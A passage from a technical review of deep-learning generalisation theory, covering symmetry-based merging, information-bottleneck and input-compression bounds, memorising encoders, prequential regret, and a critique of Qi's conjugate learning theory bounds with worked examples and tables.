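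The covering number, which is the size of the smallest subset, is computationally hard to find exactly, so Zhu and colleagues computed an upper bound. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropping gave a lower bound than flipping or rotation. On 800 images from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, changes of viewpoint gave the lowest. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with each kind of transformation as augmentation. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, cropping raised test accuracy from 85.43% to 92.52% and reduced the gap from 14.57 to 7.48 points. Flipping and rotation each gave a test accuracy just under 90%. On ShapeNet with 100 images per class, changes of viewpoint reduced the gap by 17 points, of which 10 came from higher test accuracy and the rest from lower training accuracy. On both data sets, the transformation with the lowest bound performed best, though only three or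 four were compared.

In another experiment they penalised the network whenever its output changed with the viewpoint. The results for increasing penalties show the trade-off between the gap and the error:

| Penalty | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99 | 91.81 | 8.19 |
| 1 | 99.58 | 94.68 | 4.90 |
| 10 | 95.67 | 93.56 | 2.11 |
| 100 | 92.89 | 91.85 | 1.03 |

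As the penalty increases, the gap keeps shrinking, but test accuracy peaks at a penalty of 1 and then falls back to its starting value. The covering number can't be used to predict this because, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't account for any rise in training error.

### Symmetries that hold only partly

Real data rarely have a perfect symmetry. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares two models that predict how a group of points moves, varying the amount of training data and how badly the task breaks a rotation symmetry. One model was equivariant, which means that rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The other was an ordinary network about seven times as large. Both were trained on a narrow range of orientations and tested on all of them. When the symmetry was perfect, the equivariant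 model's error fell from 0.80 to 0.44 as the training set grew to 512 examples, while the ordinary network's rose from 1.70 to 2.25. The two models did equally well only when the task broke the symmetry badly. However, the test favours the equivariant model because it includes orientations that never occur in training. The cell-counting argument assumes that training and test inputs come from the same source.

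A symmetry can also be irrelevant to the data. Wang and colleagues call it extrinsic if the transformed inputs never occur, as with handwritten 4s turned upside down. They call it incorrect if it changes the label, as when a 6 becomes a 9. In the experiments in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025), both kinds made models less accurate and made their stated confidence a worse guide to how often they were right.

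Merging inputs can hurt generalisation even when the symmetry is real. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell original data from randomly rotated copies. If all orientations were equally common, the classifier could do no better than 50%. Several standard collections of molecules, materials and 3D objects were far from uniform, so an object's orientation could help predict its label. Lawrence and colleagues also analysed a form of linear regression in which the true function is invariant and there are more weights than examples. They proved that augmentation can still increase the error if a feature that changes under the transformation correlates strongly with one that determines the answer. Merging loses no label information here, but it removes a feature that would have made the label easier to learn from a limited sample.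 In their experiments, equivariant methods still helped on some of the non-uniform data sets but not on others, particularly those where orientation predicted the label.

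## Why the argument weakens when the merging is learned

The limit based on the number of cells assumes that someone chose the cells before seeing the training data. In a neural network, each training step changes the encoder, and therefore which inputs share a cell, in response to the same examples that later determine the training error. Several researchers have still tried to extend the argument to trained networks by replacing the number of cells with mutual information.

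The starting point is the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999. It replaces the input X with a representation T that keeps as much information as possible about the label Y and as little as possible about everything else in X. One way to do this is to set a limit of r bits and find the representation with the largest I(T; Y) among those with I(X; T) ≤ r. Plotting this largest I(T; Y) against r gives the bottleneck curve.

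In the toy case with a budget of 1 bit, function A ("at least 4?") is the best choice, while function B ("odd?") would waste the bit. *Information Losses in Neural Classifiers from Sampling* (Foggo, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes the goal as a minimally sufficient representation, which keeps all the information about the label and as little about the input as that allows.

### From bits to a number of cells

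To link the bottleneck to generalisation, we need to convert a number of bits into a number of cells. Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby did this in a 2018 paper with a result known as the input compression bound. Shwartz-Ziv later included the paper in the thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

The derivation begins with the limit for k fixed cells and two labels, and then estimates k. If the input has very many components, such as pixels, each depends directly on only a few others, and a further regularity condition holds, then almost all the probability falls on about 2^H(X) roughly equally likely "typical" inputs. For example, a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads three times in four have 2^1000 possible sequences, but nearly all the probability falls on the roughly 2^811 sequences with close to 750 heads.

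Once we know T, about 2^H(X | T) typical inputs remain possible, so this is the size of a typical cell. Dividing the number of typical inputs by the size of a cell gives the number of cells:

k ≈ 2^H(X) / 2^H(X | T) = 2^I(X; T)

For function A this gives 2 cells and for function C it gives 8, both of which are correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is then

gap ≤ √( (2^I(X; T) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

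With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.13 for a representation that holds 5 bits about the input and 0.36 for one that holds 8. At 11 bits it exceeds 1. Removing one bit halves the estimated number of cells, which lowers the limit about as much as doubling the training set.

The estimate can fail even for a fixed encoder if the inputs are not roughly equally likely. Suppose the input takes one value 80% of the time and is otherwise one of a million equally likely values, each with a label fixed in advance by a coin toss. Its entropy is only about 4.7 bits, so an encoder that copies the input appears to have about 26 cells, and with 10,000 examples the formula gives a limit of 0.04 on the gap. But the sample contains only about 2,000 of the million rare values. A learner that memorises these and guesses the rest has no training error and is wrong on about 10% of new inputs.

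In *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) proved a version for fixed encoders without the assumption about typical inputs. It requires about 2^(6H/ε) / ε² examples to guarantee a gap below ε, where H is the entropy of the representation. The 1/ε in the exponent makes this version far weaker, but they show that it is unavoidable because some distributions need at least 2^((H − 1)/ε) examples. For an entropy of 2 bits and ε = 0.01, that is 2^100 examples. Real images may be nothing like these distributions, but low entropy alone does not rule out such distributions.

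### A test on infinitely wide networks

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, tried to find networks that break the input compression bound. They used the theoretical limit in which a network's layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, the network's output T for a given input varies with the random starting weights, following a bell curve with a known mean and variance. This randomness keeps I(X; T) finite and lets the researchers estimate it from above and below.

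The experiments used two-class tasks built from five image collections, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and EuroSAT (satellite images). The first experiment used nine tasks from each collection and, for each task, 100 random combinations of depth, activation function, regularisation strength and training set size (250 to 2,000 examples). The bound was evaluated at five points during training. The second experiment used all 45 pairs of classes and networks trained until they stopped changing. With δ set to 0.05, the bound should hold at least 95% of the time.

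| Images | Bound held, first experiment (%) | Bound held, second experiment (%) | Gap of one accurate network (points) | Bound for that network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 100 | 100 | −0.1 | 7.2 |
| EuroSAT | 93.6 | 95.0 | −0.9 | 25.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| SVHN | 44.5 | 27.0 | 24.6 | 28.0 |

The last two columns come from the first experiment and show, for each collection, the network with the lowest bound among the three most accurate. For these networks the bound is informative, and on CIFAR-10 it is close to the true gap. In the second experiment, the bound held for 94% of the SVHN networks with at least 80% test accuracy, and for 96% of the CIFAR-10 networks with at least 87%. But picking out these networks requires test data, which such a bound is meant to make unnecessary.

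Galloway and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on 1,000 EuroSAT images with either true or random labels. With weak regularisation, it fitted both sets of labels perfectly. The lower estimate of I(X; T) was 8.3 bits with true labels and 9.2 bits with random ones. The bound on the generalisation gap rose from 40 to 54 percentage points, while the actual gap rose much more, from 2.5 to 50. With stronger regularisation, the network fitted 71% of the random labels, and its gap of 21.3 points exceeded the bound of 15.5. However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply to training on random labels, because the training and test labels come from different sources. Among networks with no training errors, the rank correlation between the bound and the gap ranged from only 0.19 to 0.39 across the collections.

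The bound assumes a fixed encoder, but a trained network's output depends on the training labels, so the failures on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are unsurprising. Galloway and colleagues warn against extending their results to networks of ordinary width.

### The memorising encoder

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a case with a learned encoder for which the bound fails completely. Suppose the two labels are equally common, there are 1,000 training examples, and almost none of the new inputs appeared in training. A memorising encoder maps each training input to its label and every other input to 0 or 1 by a coin toss made once for each input.

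The encoder has two outputs, so it holds at most 1 bit about the input, and the formula limits the gap to about 0.05. If the network uses the encoder's output as its predicted label, it makes no training errors but is wrong on half of all new inputs, so the gap is about 0.5, ten times the limit.

Two fixed cells allow only four classifiers, so the union bound has to cover only those four. Counting only four is an error when training also chooses the cells, because the bound must then cover every classifier allowed by any cells that training could have chosen.

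We can count these choices in the toy case. There are 35 ways to divide the eight inputs into two cells of four, and each gives 1 bit of information about the input. If the training inputs are 0, 3, 5 and 6 with their true labels, six of the 35 divisions separate the labels correctly. One of the six is function A's, which gets all four remaining inputs right. Another gets all four wrong, and the other four divisions get two wrong each. The average error on new inputs is one half, which is no better than guessing, even though all six divisions compress the input to 1 bit and fit the training data.

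Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that learning the encoder from the training data "can lead to considerable overfitting", and that a vast number of random encoders have the same I(X; T). They argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, almost never arrives at such encoders, and that few remain once I(T; Y) is close to its maximum.

The first reply is hard to reconcile with the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels. If the predicted label is treated as the encoding, such a network is a memorising encoder with ten outputs, so its output carries at most 3.3 bits about the image. With 50,000 training images, the formula gives a generalisation gap of at most about 1 percentage point, but the measured gap was 90. Ordinary training may well avoid these encoders when the labels are real. But then the labels and the training method explain the generalisation,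 because the number of bits is just as small when the network memorises.

The second reply is correct if I(T; Y) refers to all inputs, but the training data provide only an estimate of it. For the memorising encoder, the estimate is the full 1 bit and the true value is close to zero. Foggo and colleagues proved that the estimated and true label information differ by at most d · I(X; T) + h(d). Here d is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the label probabilities the network has learned and the true ones, and h(d) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability d. For the memorising encoder, d is 0.5 and the limit is 1.5 bits, which allows an error of 1 bit. Compressing the input further would not help much, because the error comes from d, and the network learns the label probabilities jointly with its representation.

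### Adding a term for the encoder

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the bound by adding a term for how much the encoder depends on the training set. Write E for the encoder and S for the training set. I(E; S) is the number of bits that knowing the encoder gives, on average, about the training set. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that with high probability the gap is at most of the order

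√( (I(X; T | Y) + I(E; S) + 1) / n )

The first term, I(X; T | Y), is the information T contains about the input beyond what it contains about the label, and it equals I(X; T) − I(T; Y). It is 0 bits for function A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Unlike I(X; T), it differs between A and B, so a function scores better for merging inputs only to the extent that the merging removes information unrelated to the label.

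The second term extends the list of classifiers. Training could in principle return any of a huge number of encoders, but it is likely to return one of only about 2^I(E; S). Kawaguchi and colleagues apply the limit for a fixed encoder to each of these and combine the results with a union bound. If the encoder was trained only on other data, as when a company reuses a network trained on a public image collection and retrains just the last layers, I(E; S) is zero and the encoder counts as fixed.

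The memorising encoder no longer contradicts the bound. It stores 1,000 labels, which takes about 1,000 bits if they are unpredictable. Dividing by n = 1,000 gives 1, so the bound allows any gap.

In this formula the gap depends on the number of bits, not on 2 to that power, but the formula leaves out constants that can be large. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely cells and 1,000 examples, the encoder is fixed and I(X; T | Y) is about 9 bits. The square root of 9 ln 2 / 1,000 is 0.08, but the learner's gap was 0.18. The missing constants have to account for the difference, so we can't calculate an error rate from the number of bits alone.

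Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021), in *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*, found a similar dependence for encoders that add random noise. They bound the gap in cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The bound grows with the square root of I(X; T) and has other terms, including one that measures how well the later layers use the representation. In experiments with three kinds of noisy encoder on MNIST and CIFAR images, the mutual information followed the gap closely.

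Kawaguchi and colleagues tested their own terms in two main experiments. In the first, they trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, while holding one estimate of I(X; T) roughly constant. A second estimate of I(X; T) still varied, and its correlation with the gap in loss was 0.37. The correlation was 0.41 for I(X; T | Y) combined with the encoder term, and 0.02 for the encoder term alone.

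The second experiment used 540 image networks with different depths, batch sizes and penalties on large weights, each trained on a sample of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. Kawaguchi and colleagues computed each quantity for five layers. In theory any layer gives a valid bound, so the smallest value is the one to use.

| Quantity | Correlation with the gap in loss | Correlation with the gap in error | Rank correlation with the gap in loss |
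|---|---|---|---|
| I(X; T given Y), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| I(X; T given Y), smallest layer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Information between all weights and training set | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Sum of both terms, smallest layer | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The sum of the two terms did best on every measure, as the theory predicts. In later layers, the representation contained less information about the input but the encoder contained more about the training set, so the best layer depends on both terms. But the average of I(X; T | Y) alone ranked the networks almost as well (0.85 against 0.86 for the sum).

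These experiments are also only indirect evidence about merging. The networks contain no randomness once trained, so Kawaguchi and colleagues added noise to the activations to estimate mutual information. Two images with close but different activations then count as partly merged, even if the network keeps every image distinct. A correlation across networks also doesn't show that making one network compress more would improve it. When Kawaguchi and colleagues trained another set of small networks with an explicit penalty on information, the compression measures became worse predictors of the gap.

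### The description length of the weights

I(E; S) is hard to estimate, because both the encoder and the training set have a very large number of dimensions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, replace it with something simpler. They work mainly with the information between the encoder and the training inputs, which is never more than I(E; S), and show that the length of a code for the weights limits both quantities:

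I(E; S) ≤ H(E) ≤ H(weights) ≤ average code length of the weights

An encoder can't contain more bits of information about the data than its entropy. The weights determine the encoder, so its entropy is at most theirs. By Shannon's source coding theorem, the entropy of the weights is at most the average length, in bits, of any code that describes them.

This helps only if the code is short. A million weights stored at 32 bits each take up 32 million bits, which makes the bound useless for 15,000 examples. Yang and colleagues therefore look for a better measure during training, using prequential coding, an idea from data compression.

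Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training labels to a receiver who already has the images, the starting weights and the training program. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both parties train the same network on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the current network gives it. A label with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits. The network has no labels to train on before the first block, so with ten classes each label in that block takes about 3.3 bits.

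The prequential regret is the total number of bits needed to send the labels this way, minus the number needed if both parties had the fully trained network from the start. By the end, the receiver has reconstructed the trained network without being sent its weights, so the extra bits must in some sense include a description of them. Yang and colleagues proved that the average regret is at least the description length of the weights, when the code for the weights is based on how often the training procedure would produce them. The proof depends on a condition they could not check directly. They expect it to hold when many sets of labels would lead to the same weights, and to fail when the network underfits or memorises strongly.

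In a repeat of Kawaguchi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with the same 540 settings, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, in both loss and error. The best measure in the original study had correlations of 0.85 for loss and 0.76 for error. For 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regret's correlations were also at least 0.9.

Part of this correlation is built in, because the regret adds up losses on blocks that the network has not yet trained on. With 40 blocks that expand the training set by a constant factor from 100 images to 15,000, the last block contains about 1,800 images, and the network that predicts them has trained on the other 13,200. Its loss on those 1,800 images estimates its error on new data. The regret then subtracts the final training loss, much as the generalisation gap does.

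Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the test error from the regret, but it never excludes any error rate, even 100%. Their theorem considers every way of splitting the data into training and test examples, and excludes only outcomes whose probability under a random split is below a threshold. If a network is right on every training example and wrong on every test example, exactly one split puts all the errors in the test set, so the probability is 1 divided by the number of splits. The threshold is always lower, because it is that same probability multiplied by δ/2 and a factor of at most 1. The case for the regret as a measure of generalisation therefore rests on the correlations.

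Even if we accept those correlations, they are about compressing the weights, not merging inputs. Function C has a very short description ("copy the input") but merges nothing. The memorising encoder merges all inputs into two cells, but its description has to include 1,000 labels. A network with a short description can therefore generalise well whether or not it merges inputs in its hidden layers.

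### Which inputs share a cell

Kolchinsky and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if we know all the probabilities exactly and so have no sampling error. They show that when each input has exactly one correct label, the bottleneck has trivial solutions at every point of its curve. One outputs the correct label with probability α and 0 otherwise. In the toy case with α = 1/2, this output holds 0.31 bits about the input, all of it about the label. No representation that holds 0.31 bits about the input can hold more about the label, yet this one simply discards the label at random half of the time.

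The usual way of exploring the curve also fails. Researchers normally maximise I(T; Y) − β · I(X; T) and vary β between 0 and 1 to change the weight on compression. When the label is a function of the input, the label itself is an optimal representation for every β in this range, so changing β does not produce different trade-offs. Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove that the layers of an accurate network can differ only in how much they compress, since all of them must keep nearly all the information about the label. All three results hold approximately when the inputs almost determine the labels.

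They conclude that a representation can be optimal in the bottleneck's sense without being useful. This is because mutual information depends on the probabilities of the cells and labels but not on what the inputs are like. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles, all equally common. A representation that keeps only the distinction between animals and vehicles holds 0.97 bits about the image and 0.97 bits about the label. One that puts cats, frogs, ships and trucks in one cell and the other six classes in another has the same two values, and both representations lie on the bottleneck curve. We expect the first grouping to be easier to learn from a small sample, because animals look more like each other than frogs look like trucks. The earlier results on symmetries of images relied on the assumption that similar inputs get similar outputs, but neither I(X; T) nor I(T; Y) depends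 on how similar the inputs are.

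## Generalisation bounds that count merged inputs

The bounds for learned encoders measure merging in bits. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, submitted in February 2026, Binchuan Qi counts distinct outputs instead and puts the count directly into a bound on the generalisation gap. The paper's Theorem 22 gives the bound as

Pr(gap ≥ ε) ≤ k · C · γ² · (1 − ‖q‖²) / (4nε²)

The probability is over the random draw of the training sample, and the symbols have these meanings:

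- The gap is the difference between the average loss on new data and on the training sample, ignoring its sign, and ε is the largest gap we are willing to tolerate.
- k is the number of distinct outputs. Qi writes it as the number of possible inputs minus the count loss, so each additional merger lowers the bound.
- C is the number of labels and n is the number of training examples.
- γ is the largest loss the model could have on any possible input paired with any label.
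- ‖q‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all input–label pairs, so 1 − ‖q‖² is the probability that two random draws give different pairs. It is close to 1 for photographs, and 0 if the same pair comes up every time.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, γ is log(1/p_min), where p_min is the lowest probability the model gives to any label on any input.

### From sampling error to a count of outputs

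Let q(z) be the true probability of an input–label pair z, q̂(z) its share of the training sample, and ℓ(z) the model's loss on it. The generalisation gap is then |Σ (q(z) − q̂(z)) ℓ(z)|. Qi bounds it in four steps.

1. Centre the loss. The true probabilities and the sample shares each add up to 1, so their differences add up to 0, and subtracting a constant from every loss leaves the gap unchanged. After subtracting γ/2, every loss lies between −γ/2 and γ/2, so the gap is at most (γ/2) Σ |q(z) − q̂(z)|.
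2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a sum of m absolute values is at most √m times the square root of the sum of their squares. Here m is |X| · C, where |X| is the number of possible inputs.
3. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative reaches t with probability at most its average divided by t. The quantity here is the squared gap. Over random samples, the squared error in one pair's share averages q(z)(1 − q(z))/n, and these averages add up to (1 − ‖q‖²)/n. The result is Qi's formula with |X| in place of k.
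4. Replace |X| with k.

Qi asserts the last step on the grounds that outputs and labels together give "the relevant cardinality". We can justify it by grouping input-label pairs. The loss depends on an input only through the model's output, so pairs with the same output and label have the same loss. If we group these pairs together, there are at most k · C groups, and the first three steps work for groups as they do for pairs. Grouping also can't increase the factor 1 − ‖q‖², because (a + b)² is at least a² + b². The theorem therefore holds for a fixed model, and its bound could be made tighter.

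In the toy case, the eight input–label pairs each have probability 1/8, so 1 − ‖q‖² is 7/8. The table compares the factor that multiplies γ²/(4nε²) in Qi's formula with the factor we get when we count only the groups that occur and use their probabilities.

| Function | Distinct outputs | Multiplier in Qi's formula | Multiplier with occurring groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (at least 4?) | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
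| B (odd?) | 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| C (the input itself) | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| D (remainder after division by 4) | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Qi's formula gives A and B the same multiplier. The finer count distinguishes them, because each of B's cells contains both labels and so splits into two groups. The finer count also removes D's advantage over C, since D merges only inputs with different labels.

### What the count adds for a fixed model

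If the model is fixed before we draw the sample, we don't need to count anything. The training loss is then an average of n independent losses, each between 0 and γ. The variance of such a loss is at most γ²/4, which it reaches when half the losses are 0 and half are γ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average strays far from its expected value, therefore gives

Pr(gap ≥ ε) ≤ γ² / (4nε²)

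This is Qi's bound with a multiplier of 1 for every function. Qi's own multiplier is smaller than 1 only if the data hardly vary. With ten outputs and ten classes, a single input–label pair would have to make up more than 99% of the data.

Suppose there are 60,000 training examples, as in MNIST, with ten classes, γ = 1 and a tolerated gap of 0.1. Taking 1 − ‖q‖² as 1, the two bounds are:

| Distinct outputs | Qi's bound | Chebyshev's bound |
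|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 60,000 | 250 | 0.0004 |

With 240 or more outputs, Qi's bound is uninformative because it allows any probability up to 1. Even with ten outputs, it is a hundred times weaker than the bound that ignores merging.

Choosing γ = 1 also makes the bound look tighter than it is for cross-entropy. That value suits the error rate, where the loss on each prediction is 0 or 1, and the proof covers that case too. But with ten classes, at least one label must have a probability of 0.1 or less, so the largest cross-entropy loss is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Setting γ to 2.3 raises the bound for ten outputs from 0.04 to 0.22. If the model ever gives a label a probability of one in a thousand, γ is at least 6.9 and the bound for ten outputs is about 2.

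The proof first replaces every sampling error with its absolute value, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces the count. The absolute values allow for a worst case in which the model's loss is low on every pair that the sample over-represents and high on every pair that it under-represents. With a fixed model, this could happen only by chance, and the sampling errors mostly cancel. A model that has memorised its sample comes much closer to the worst case.

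### Models that depend on their sample

Markov's inequality requires an average over all possible samples. Qi takes this average while holding the model fixed, but a trained model changes with its sample. For the memorising encoder with 1,000 examples, the formula puts the probability of an error-rate gap of 40 percentage points or more at no more than 0.6%, yet the gap is about 50 points for practically every sample. For the predicted labels of Zhang and colleagues' random-label network, it puts the probability of a gap of 50 points or more at 0.2%, and the measured gap was 90 points.

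The problem arises at the fourth step. Before that, the proof compares the true and sampled frequencies of individual input–label pairs, which don't depend on the model. The inequality from the first step therefore holds for all models at once, including the one that training picks, provided that no model's loss can exceed γ. So the version with |X| applies to trained networks, but it is useless for CIFAR-10, where |X| is 2^24,576. Replacing |X| with k makes the bound informative, but the groups then depend on the model, which depends on the sample. Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound includes a term for this dependence, but Qi's formula does not.

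If the cells are fixed in advance, the groups stay the same whatever the later layers learn, and k is the right number to use. The bound then holds for every classifier built on those cells, even one chosen after seeing the data, which Chebyshev's inequality for a single model can't guarantee. It is still weaker than the union bound from the discussion of fixed merging. With ten cells, two labels and 1,000 examples, the union bound limits the gap in the error rate to 0.07 with 95% confidence, while Qi's formula limits it to 0.32. Much of the difference comes from Markov's inequality, which makes the limit grow with 1/δ instead of log(1/δ) as the permitted failure probability δ shrinks.

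An earlier paper by the same author avoids the problem of sample dependence in another way. Qi (2024), in *Error Bounds of Supervised Classification from Information-Theoretic Perspective*, uses the same centring step and the same inequality of Markov, but has no count of outputs. In place of Cauchy–Schwarz, the proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the sum of absolute differences by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is

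Pr(gap ≥ ε) ≤ γ² · E[D(q̂ ‖ q)] / (2ε²)

where E stands for an average over the true distributions that could have produced the observed sample. Because the sample is now given, a model trained on it counts as fixed, and the objection disappears.

In exchange, we need a prior belief about which true distributions are plausible. *Probability Distribution Learning Framework and Its Application in Deep Learning* (Qi, Gong and Li, 2024) assumes that all of them are equally plausible before any data arrive. This makes the bound vacuous for images, because almost none of the possible pairs appear in the sample and the prior puts nearly all the probability on the missing ones. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average divergence is about 17,000 nats, but the bound can be below 1 only if the divergence is below 2ε²/γ².

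The papers' results also conflict on evenly spread data. In 2024, Qi argued that a more uniform sample goes with a smaller bound on the gap. In the 2026 theorem, a more uniform true distribution raises the bound because it increases 1 − ‖q‖².

### A bound that falls as the fit gets worse

Theorem 20 in Qi's 2026 paper uses label information loss instead of the count and involves no probability of failure. Write X′ and Y′ for an input and label picked at random from the training sample. If the loss on new data is at least as high as the training loss, which is the usual case, then

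gap ≤ γ − H(Y′ | X′) − label information loss on the training sample

The more label information the model destroys, the lower this bound is. If W′ is the model's output on X′, the last two terms add up to H(Y′ | W′), the uncertainty about the label given only the output. By the theorem, the gap is therefore at most γ − H(Y′ | W′).

The proof subtracts a lower limit on the training loss from an upper limit on the loss on new data. The upper limit is γ by definition. The lower limit comes from merging, because a model must make the same prediction for all inputs with the same output. Suppose ten training images share an output, eight of cats and two of dogs. The best prediction is a cat probability of 0.8, which gives an average loss of 0.72 bits. Averaged over all outputs, the lowest possible training loss is H(Y′ | W′). Label information loss thus reduces the bound on the gap by raising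 the lower limit on the training loss, without changing the upper limit on the loss on new data.

A constant classifier gains the most from this because it loses all the label information. We can compare two classifiers on the training inputs 0, 3, 5 and 6 with their true labels. One gives probability 0.99 to the label that function A implies, and the other always gives each label probability 0.5.

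| Classifier | Largest loss, γ (bits) | Lowest possible training loss (bits) | Bound on the gap (bits) | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function A's label, at 0.99 | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 | 0% |
| Both labels, at 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The bound is correct for both classifiers. The constant classifier has a generalisation gap of zero, as its bound implies. The other also has a gap of zero, because its loss is the same small amount on every input, but its bound is 6.6 bits.

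The theorem also bounds the loss on new data, which is the training loss plus the gap. If the training loss is as low as the outputs allow, this bound is exactly γ, however many inputs the model merges. The bound then adds no information, because γ is by definition the largest possible loss.

Two other parts of the theory favour the constant classifier in the same way. Qi shows that the bound rises with the mutual information between inputs and labels, and Qi and colleagues had earlier reported a similar relation for their own measure of error. When labels depend more strongly on inputs, a model can reach a lower training loss, which leaves more room for a gap. Qi also argues that penalties on large weights help generalisation by reducing γ. The proof applies near the point where all weights are zero. There, γ has its lowest possible value, log C, but the network ignores its input and gives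 every label the same probability.

### Merging in moderation

Qi recommends "moderate compression", which means merging inputs that have the same expected label (the same class probabilities), rather than merging everything. Such a merger, like those of function A, lowers k in Theorem 22 and loses no label information, so it does not raise the achievable training loss.

This rule is sensible, and the finer count of groups gives it some support for fixed models, since A's multiplier falls to 1 while B's stays at 3. But the condition is in Qi's commentary, not in the formula. The multiplier in Theorem 22 is lowest for a model that gives every input the same output, whatever the labels are. The harm from merging too much shows up in a separate result in the paper, the lower limit on the training loss, so we need both results to get a trade-off.

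Theorem 20 doesn't support the rule either. Merging inputs with the same expected label doesn't change its bound, and only mergers that destroy label information lower it. Qi nonetheless describes larger values of this loss, "up to a theoretical maximum", as a sign of beneficial compression, although the constant classifier attains that maximum.

Qi proposes that practitioners monitor three quantities during training: the largest loss γ, the count loss and the label information loss. These would supplement test sets, especially in fields such as medical diagnosis. Qi argues that a test set is informative only if it resembles the data the model will receive in use, and that it often does not. The three quantities are supposed to require only the model and its training data.

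That is true of the label information loss on the training sample. But γ is a maximum over all possible inputs, and the count loss also covers all of them, so neither can be fully determined from training images. A designer could cap γ by preventing the model from giving any label a probability below, say, 0.001. Theorem 22 also assumes that the training sample comes from the same source as the new data, the assumption Qi criticises in test sets.

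Monitoring would also have failed to distinguish Zhang and colleagues' random-label network from the one trained on true labels. Both fitted their CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly, so both had zero label information loss on the training sample, and the number of predicted labels was also the same. Theorem 20 reduces to a gap of at most γ for each network, and γ measures how extreme a network's predictions can be, not whether they are right. A test set did show the difference. With 10,000 test images from the same source, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence.

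### What the experiments measured

The abstract of Qi's paper states that extensive experiments "validate all theoretical predictions", but the experiments are about a different part of the theory, the part that explains why training reduces the training loss.

The gradient for one example lists how the loss on that example changes with each weight. Let e be the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The squared length of the gradient equals eᵀAe, where A is a matrix that describes how the model's scores respond to the weights. The squared length of e therefore lies between the squared length of the gradient divided by A's largest eigenvalue and the same quantity divided by A's smallest. For example, if the squared length of the gradient is 1 and the eigenvalues range from 2 to 8, the squared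 length of e is between 1/8 and 1/2.

Qi tracked these limits while training three image classifiers: LeNet (a small early convolutional network), ResNet18, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Qi trained each network with cross-entropy and with squared error, for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 or 60 passes through a 16-image version of each. The prediction error stayed between its limits throughout, and its correlation with them, measured over short stretches of training, approached 1 soon after the start. On the 16-image sets, the prediction error also followed the squared gradient closely once the eigenvalues had settled.

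The limits follow from linear algebra whenever the smallest eigenvalue is positive, so they were almost certain to hold. The correlations are more informative because they show that the limits moved with the training error. In further experiments, Qi varied the depth of untrained networks from 1 to 100 blocks and their width from 16 to 1,600, and measured the eigenvalues on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The eigenvalues shrank rapidly with depth in networks without skip connections (which carry a block's input past the block unchanged) and grew with depth in networks that had them.

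None of these experiments reports a generalisation gap, a number of distinct outputs or a label information loss, so they provide no evidence for or against Theorems 20 and 22, or for the proposal to monitor merging. A test of that proposal would need to compare networks with similar training losses but different amounts of merging, and check whether those that merge more have smaller generalisation gaps.

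Qi lists two limitations. An assumption about gradients may stop holding during training, and the assumption of finitely many inputs needs more analysis of the effect of the chosen granularity. The granularity of the outputs matters just as much for Theorem 22, since rounding can change the count for one network from 60,000 to ten, which moves the bound in the MNIST-sized example from 250 to 0.04. With cross-entropy, however, coarse rounding can also make the bound infinite. If a label's probability rounds down to zero, the loss for that label is log(1/0), and γ has no upper limit.

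## Whether networks lose information about inputs during training

Trained networks must merge inputs for a bound that depends on merging to explain why they generalise. Researchers have tried to check whether they do by measuring how much information each layer holds about the input during training, but have disagreed about the results since 2017.

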